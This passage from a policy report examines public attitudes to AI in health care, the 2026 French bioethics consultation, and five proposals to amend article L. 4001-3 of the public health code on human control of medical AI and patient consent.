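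Behaviour can also differ from opinion when AI replaces a person. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* also describes an experiment by Longoni and colleagues in which 40% of people signed up for a free stress diagnosis by a human and 26% for one by a computer, although both were said to be equally accurate. This reluctance to use the computer is much weaker than the near-unanimous preference for doctors in surveys would suggest.

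#### What people remember of a notice

Researchers have measured whether people agree far more often than whether they remember what they were told. The British labelling experiment by Reis and colleagues tested memory incidentally, by asking participants at the end who had supposedly written the advice. Of the 1,367 who finished, 137 chose the wrong source, although they had read the label on a computer only minutes earlier. A patient in pain who passes a poster in a waiting room will probably remember less.

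In Pew's survey, 46% of Americans were unsure whether a provider had ever used AI in their care, and 16% believed that one had. Of that 16%, only 22% thought they understood very or extremely well how it was used. Some patients may never have received a notice, and others may have forgotten it. A hospital could find out which by asking patients, a week after their visit, whether software had analysed their scan and whom they would contact about a doubtful result.

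### From wishes to legal duties

In the multinational survey, 72% of respondents had little or no knowledge of AI. This weakens their answers on matters of fact, such as whether a doctor's review makes a diagnosis safer. Their wishes still matter, because patients do not need technical knowledge to want a person to be accountable for a decision.

Surveys seldom distinguish patients who want a doctor to catch errors from those who want a person to be responsible. The results of the experiments on clinicians might change the first group's minds, but not the second's. A legislator would need to know how many people are in each group, because the first group's wish depends on evidence from trials, while a doctor could satisfy the second by taking responsibility without rereading every image.

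Opposition to AI in health care may not fade as the software improves. A survey for Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) found that the share of American adults open to AI in health care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. In the same survey, 51% had relied on AI for an important health decision without consulting a professional. People may want strict supervision of the software hospitals use, even if they use AI unsupervised themselves.

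The questions also leave out what people would have to give up to get what they ask for. Bracic and colleagues told participants that all visits cost the same. In the Ipsos survey, 38% of French adults said that it takes four days or more to get an appointment with a general practitioner. A survey would be more useful to Parliament if it asked people to choose between a program's reading of a scan tonight and a radiologist's tomorrow, stated the error rate of each, and included people who live far from a hospital.

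Even a perfect survey would not settle what the law should require. A majority of Americans want to be notified when AI schedules appointments, but a legislature may reasonably decide that such notices would distract patients from more important ones. Conversely, a right to refuse exists mainly for the few who would use it, so a refusal rate of 0.5% is not a reason to deny it. The low rate mostly suggests that granting the right would add little burden where a human service already exists.

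## The 2026 French consultation and proposals for the next law

The organisers of the 2026 French consultation mainly wanted to gather arguments rather than count opinions. They also asked organisations which laws they would change, and several proposed rewriting article L. 4001-3, the article on AI in the public health code.

### Who took part

Digital technology and AI, one of the consultation's ten themes, drew 2,151 people to 30 regional meetings, roughly a tenth of the 20,000 or so participants overall. Regional ethics centres ran the meetings, which ranged from lectures with a debate to workshops, and the organisers made a particular effort to reach young people. An introductory document from one of these centres, the Espace de réflexion éthique Occitanie, discussed online shopping, voice assistants and chatbots before it turned to health. People introduced to the subject this way may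 well have been thinking more about ChatGPT than about medical software such as fracture-detection programs.

The CCNE also approached about 180 organisations, and others could ask for a hearing. Of the 118 hearings, 22 dealt with digital technology and AI, half of them with associations and schools of thought and half with learned societies and institutions. Reproduction came up in 54 hearings. Each organisation sent two or three pages beforehand, including the legal changes it proposed. CCNE members then listened without debating the proposals, so organisations apparently did not have to defend the cost of an idea or explain how a judge would apply it.

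The participants were not a representative sample, as the CCNE (2026) repeated in its press kit. People who spend an evening discussing medical AI probably have stronger views on it than those who don't. The AI chapter of the synthesis report uses phrases such as "some participants" and "a large part" instead of vote counts, so readers can't tell how many people held each view. A committee of 30 citizens chosen by lot might have partly made up for this if it had discussed AI, but its two subjects were genetic tests and restraint in medicine.

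The synthesis report is not the CCNE's official position either. Pierre-Henri Duée, a former member, led the group that wrote it, and the committee's president, Jean-François Delfraissy, corrected it. The full committee discussed the text on 4 June 2026 and some members' remarks went into it, but the committee did not adopt it.

The AI chapter also leaves almost every organisation unnamed. Readers learn that "an institution" wants a new right for patients, but not how many hospitals or people it represents. One exception is the CCNEN, the national ethics committee for digital technology, which organised several of the debates and gave evidence at two hearings. It wanted doctors to stay in charge of AI tools, with proper training and a clearer division of responsibility between doctors and developers.

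### What participants wanted

Participants generally expected AI to improve diagnosis, save time and reduce mistakes caused by tiredness or prejudice. They accepted it provided that people keep strict control of medical decisions, and they refused to let it replace professionals. Duée's group describes this refusal as the main point of consensus. A minority, notably among medical students, hoped that AI would transform medical practice as well as assist it. Some participants warned that using software to make up for a shortage of doctors would hide a deeper retreat by the health system.

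The participants in these meetings were self-selected, but that probably does not explain their demand for human control. Most patients in the 43-country hospital survey also wanted the doctor to make the final decision.

Participants' most widely shared fear was losing human contact, attention and trust, followed by errors and unreliable systems. This matters for the law because a radiologist who rereads every film but never meets the patient provides human control without human contact. Participants were readier to accept AI in organising the health system than in medical consultations. Among pupils, those who had already used mental health chatbots had the strongest reservations about them.

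Views on consent were less uniform. Some participants thought that professionals should always tell patients about AI, and many regarded the patient's explicit consent as essential. They also doubted that patients can give informed consent without understanding what a system is for or how it works. Six months after the meetings ended, HAS and CNIL published a final guide that, contrary to what many participants wanted, included no general duty to obtain such consent.

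Several associations reported at their hearings that a growing number of patients receive examination or imaging reports that no professional has reread. The chapter gives no figures, names no hospitals and does not establish that software wrote the reports. If software did write them, HAS and CNIL would probably consider the practice unlawful already, and inspections would help those patients more than a new legal principle.

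### Little change since 2018

Duée's group considers the lessons of 2026 largely similar to those of 2018. In both years, people welcomed AI in health, with reservations, and wanted human control, protection of their data and attention to those who struggle with digital tools. The main new factor is generative AI, which has changed how patients look for advice and how doctors work.

The CCNE's 2018 synthesis was not an opinion of the committee either. In opinion 129, which followed that September, the committee wanted human supervision but little binding law. It preferred "soft law", or non-binding guidance, under the direction of HAS, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le CCNE se méfie de l'intelligence artificielle*. In January 2023, the CCNE and a pilot committee on digital ethics repeated that humans must keep control of AI in diagnosis, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *IA et diagnostic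 médical* reported. The 2026 HAS and CNIL guide is much closer to the soft-law approach than to what many participants now want.

Eight years after opinion 129 recommended supervision, people are still asking for it, and some organisations also want enforceable rights. This may be because the 2021 bioethics law kept the duty to inform but left out both supervision and consent. But people might have asked for human control whatever the law contained, since few of those at the meetings are likely to have known the wording of article L. 4001-3.

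### Five ideas for article L. 4001-3

The article currently requires the professional to make sure the patient knows about the AI, but it does not require the professional to check the result, and it gives the patient no right to refuse. The AI chapter contains no draft clauses, so the last column of the table is inferred from the aim of each idea.

| Idea | Who raised it | What the article would gain |
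|---|---|---|
| Non-substitution | Some associations | Human responsibility for every medical decision, and effective human control of the AI |
| Right to a decision without AI | One institution; a school of thought wanted a similar freedom | A patient's right to an exclusively human assessment |
| Explicit consent | A large part of those at the regional meetings | A duty to obtain the patient's agreement |
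| Continuing consent | The report's writers, as a question | Updated information and renewed agreement during care |
| Regular checks | Other associations | Evaluations to detect passive reliance on AI |

#### Non-substitution

The associations want a human to be responsible for every medical decision and to have effective control of the AI. A hospital can meet the first demand by having someone sign off on the decision, but effective control requires someone to examine the scan. If Parliament kept "responsibility" and dropped "control" as a compromise, the law would allow people to approve the AI's output without checking it.

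The term "medical decision" is hard to define. The sepsis program described earlier scans each patient's record 96 times a day, which makes 28,800 results a day in a hospital with 300 patients. Nearly all of these results raise no alert, so no nurse comes, and nobody reviews them. Read literally, the principle of guaranteed human intervention would forbid the program, because each unreviewed result would count as a medical decision.

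Parliament could limit the rule to decisions that a professional would otherwise have made. That would exempt the sepsis program but create a loophole. A hospital that abolished its night radiologist in 2025 and bought a fracture program in 2026 could argue that the program had replaced nobody, although this is the kind of substitution participants feared. A list of protected acts, such as making a diagnosis, withholding treatment and setting a dose, would be safer. The ministerial order that article L. 4001-3 provides for could, once issued, keep the list up to date.

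The principle also does not specify which human must be in control. In a narrower and more practical proposal, one learned society asked for the law to reserve the purchase of skin-mapping systems for dermatologists and the centres where they work, and to require training for anyone else who uses a screening tool. Health professionals who are not dermatologists can now examine a mole with a dermatoscope, a magnifier for the skin, linked to an AI program. The society complained that some patients then go to surgery without a dermatologist having checked the result, and that others receive a cancer diagnosis with no medical support. Dermatologists have an obvious interest in the proposed rule, and some patients go elsewhere because the wait for a specialist is too long. Still, unlike the principle, it specifies what competence the human must have.

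#### A right to a decision without AI

The institution wants patients to be able to request an exclusively human assessment "when the situation justifies it". If the doctor decides whether it does, the patient has little more than a right to ask, whereas the condition restricts nothing if the patient decides. The school of thought left out this condition and argued that autonomy includes the freedom to accept or refuse AI and to seek a human opinion.

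Timing is a bigger problem. A doctor who has already seen "no fracture" on the screen can't forget it, so she can't give an exclusively human assessment. The patient therefore has to learn about the program before the doctor opens it, or a colleague who hasn't seen the result has to take over. Article L. 4001-3 doesn't specify when the patient must be informed, and the usual notice in Renner and colleagues' draft guide is a sentence in the report, which arrives too late. Parliament would have to change the rule on notice before the new right could work.

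The word "exclusively" also needs a limit, since some scanners use AI to build the image. A workable clause would cover software that interprets a patient's results and exclude software that only produces them. No wording will make it possible to detect whether a doctor privately consulted a chatbot.

The clause must also specify which kind of clinician the patient can ask for. A right to a human, with no further detail, would entitle the man only to have the emergency doctor read his wrist film with the program switched off. If he wants a radiologist, keeping one available costs much more than having the film read. If a small hospital X-rays 30 patients a night and 0.5% of them ask for a radiologist, which was the refusal rate in the Scottish breast screening study, it would get one request about every seven nights. A radiologist working 12 hours a night would be on duty for about 80 hours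 for each request.

If twenty such hospitals shared a remote radiologist, they would make about three requests a night between them, which is easier to justify. Terra Nova's *IA et santé* (2024), a report from a French think tank, recommended support for a similar arrangement, in which specialists would provide the human guarantee by telemedicine under a strict and traceable protocol. The doctor beside the patient can do what the remote radiologist can't, such as pressing on the wrist.

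Guaranteeing patients a human alternative to AI would require funding. If hospitals must find the money in their existing budgets, other patients will wait longer. If patients pay a supplement, only those who can afford it will have the right. Public health insurance could spread the cost, but article 40 of the French constitution bars members of Parliament from proposing measures that create or increase public spending. A deputy's amendment to fund the human alternative might therefore be inadmissible, and the right would probably go unfunded unless the government proposed the spending itself.

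#### Explicit consent

Replacing "has been informed" with "has explicitly consented" would be easy to draft but much harder to apply. During one visit, the man with the suspected wrist fracture might encounter software that ranks him in the queue, sharpens the X-ray, looks for a fracture, transcribes the conversation and drafts the letter to his family doctor. The article currently covers medical devices that learned from massive data, so under a consent rule with the same scope, he might have to agree to the sharpening but not to the use of a general chatbot that influenced the diagnosis. It would be better to require consent whenever the software's output could change a decision about a patient's care, whatever the product's legal category.

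The amendment would also have to entitle a patient who refuses the program to a reading by someone else.

Participants wanted consent as an extra protection, but requiring it could weaken the human control they wanted even more. Explicit consent can lift the EU ban on fully automated decisions, so a hospital whose patients had all signed could argue that it no longer needed a doctor to check the result. French medical law would probably defeat that argument, but an amendment on consent should rule it out by stating that the patient's agreement never relieves the professional of the duty to check. The EU regulation leaves room for this because it allows a national law to provide that consent does not suffice for the use of health data.

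#### Continuing consent

Duée's group raises the question of a "more continuous" consent, with up-to-date and understandable information throughout the patient's care. Their reason is that consent given once before a procedure fits poorly with complex systems that keep changing. The AI chapter does not attribute this idea to any organisation.

A legislator would have to specify which changes require a new conversation. A numerical trigger, such as a rise in missed fractures from 5% to 6%, would be hard to apply. To detect a change that small with reasonable confidence, a hospital would need about 8,000 fractures read by the old version and another 8,000 read by the new one. Few hospitals could collect that many before the next update.

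The manufacturer is better placed to test for changes caused by an update. Article L. 4001-3 requires designers to make the algorithm's workings explainable to users, but not to report what an update changes, so an amendment would first have to add that duty. It could then require renewed consent only from patients in long-term care, and only when the software's role or known errors change.

#### Checks on passive reliance

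Some associations fear that professionals will merely carry out what machines recommend, and they propose regular evaluations to prevent dependence and passivity. This is the most useful of the five ideas for verifying human control, because it would produce evidence about what doctors do. But the chapter does not specify what an evaluator should measure, and the easiest measure, how often doctors agree with the program, is a poor one.

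A stronger test would mix old films on which the program missed a fracture into a radiologist's reading list, as airports insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans. If a radiologist normally catches half of the program's errors, the chance of missing five out of five is about 3%. Someone who misses all five is therefore probably not looking or can't detect that kind of fracture, and in both cases the check isn't working.

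This would not work for the emergency doctor, because an old film has no patient attached, so she would recognise the test at once. Her hospital would have to test her in separate sessions, where she would presumably take more care than on a crowded night. The hospital could also use its records of how she handled each film.

The law would also need a body to check compliance. HAS already uses two criteria on AI in hospital certification and could ask to see the test results, but this would not cover doctors in independent practice. If hospitals used the results mainly to discipline individuals, doctors would have good reason to resist the tests. Poor results across a whole department are more likely to come from the workload or the way the program displays its findings, both of which the hospital can change.

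### The writers' own doubts

Duée's group reports the demand for human control, then asks whether such control is realistic when the technology moves so fast. The group suggests that the real task may instead be to train professionals and the public in digital culture and critical judgement.

The doubt is justified, but more because doctors and programs can find the same cases difficult than because programs change quickly. That shared difficulty was the main reason the human check failed in the lung pathology trial, and the check would have failed in the same way if nobody had ever updated the program. Updates do weaken the evidence, because a hospital that has shown that its doctors catch one version's errors knows less about whether they will catch the next version's.

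The doubt is more convincing than the suggested alternative of relying on doctors' critical judgement. The Pakistani trial showed that flawed advice can mislead even trained doctors. If a trained doctor with a legal duty to control the program can't do so, it is hard to see how the same doctor's critical judgement could without that duty. Training may help, but it doesn't replace deciding who checks what and how much time they have to do it.

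Learned societies and institutions raised some of the doubts about consent in their hearings. They argued that patients need information suited to their own situation, but AI results come with much the same information for everyone, and nobody can retrace all the steps behind them. Consent then risks becoming a formality based on delegated trust. They also questioned whether consent is valid when the doctor cannot explain how she uses AI or has no time to do so.

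Lack of time also affects consent to surgery, where the usual answer is to make time. Duée's group instead concludes that the principle of free and informed consent needs rethinking, and describes consent as a sign of the patient's trust in the professional and the health system. That is a risky basis for a legal rule, because a patient can trust his doctor completely and still prefer a reading without the program, while another can sign without any trust because he is in pain. If agreement counts as trust, refusal starts to look like an accusation, and patients who want to refuse may keep quiet.

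### Opinion 153

The CCNE gave its own view in early December 2026 in opinion 153, on bioethical questions for future generations. In its announcement, the CCNE calls the opinion a "compass" for the next bioethics law and names two main directions: to keep questioning scientific progress, and to begin reflecting on what determines people's health.

AI appears under the second of these. The committee lists digital tools and AI alongside climate, environment, food and financial constraints as influences on the health of present and future generations. It says ethics requires attention to the risks of all these factors and calls for prevention strategies, in which France has so far invested little. The announcement leaves detailed recommendations to the opinion itself. In the announcement, the committee makes no recommendations on human control of medical AI, consent or article L. 4001-3, and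 takes no position on any of the five ideas from the consultation.

Early reactions focused on subjects other than AI. The headline of Gènéthique's *Après les Etats généraux de la bioéthique, le CCNE rend son avis* (2026) quotes two criticisms, that the underlying reflection is "unfinished" and that the recommendations are out of step with the committee's long-term vocation. The site filed the article under assisted reproduction, embryos and prenatal diagnosis, although it has a heading for AI. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Autoconservation ovocytaire, DPI-A, GPA…* (2026) led with egg freezing, embryo testing and surrogacy. Assisted reproduction delayed the 2021 law, and the AI article may get little debate this time. That would make careful drafting beforehand more important, since few members of parliament are likely to correct a bad clause during a late-night sitting.

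### When Parliament might act

The announcement gives no date for the bill. For the previous law, ten months passed between the CCNE's opinion and the government's bill, and nearly three years between the opinion and the law. At the same pace, the next bill would come in October 2027, after that year's presidential election, and the law in late 2029. By then the AI Act's rules for high-risk medical devices should have applied for more than a year, so Parliament would be adding to European duties that hospitals already had to meet.

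Deputies can act sooner on a single point. Claereboudt (2026), in *PMA*, reports that on 2 December they approved at first reading a separate bill to allow embryos to be tested, in some cases, for an abnormal number of chromosomes. A member could likewise propose a short bill on article L. 4001-3, as long as it did not require new public spending. The health minister could act even faster by writing a requirement of human review into the missing order. A right to refuse AI, or a general duty to obtain consent, would almost certainly need a vote in Parliament.
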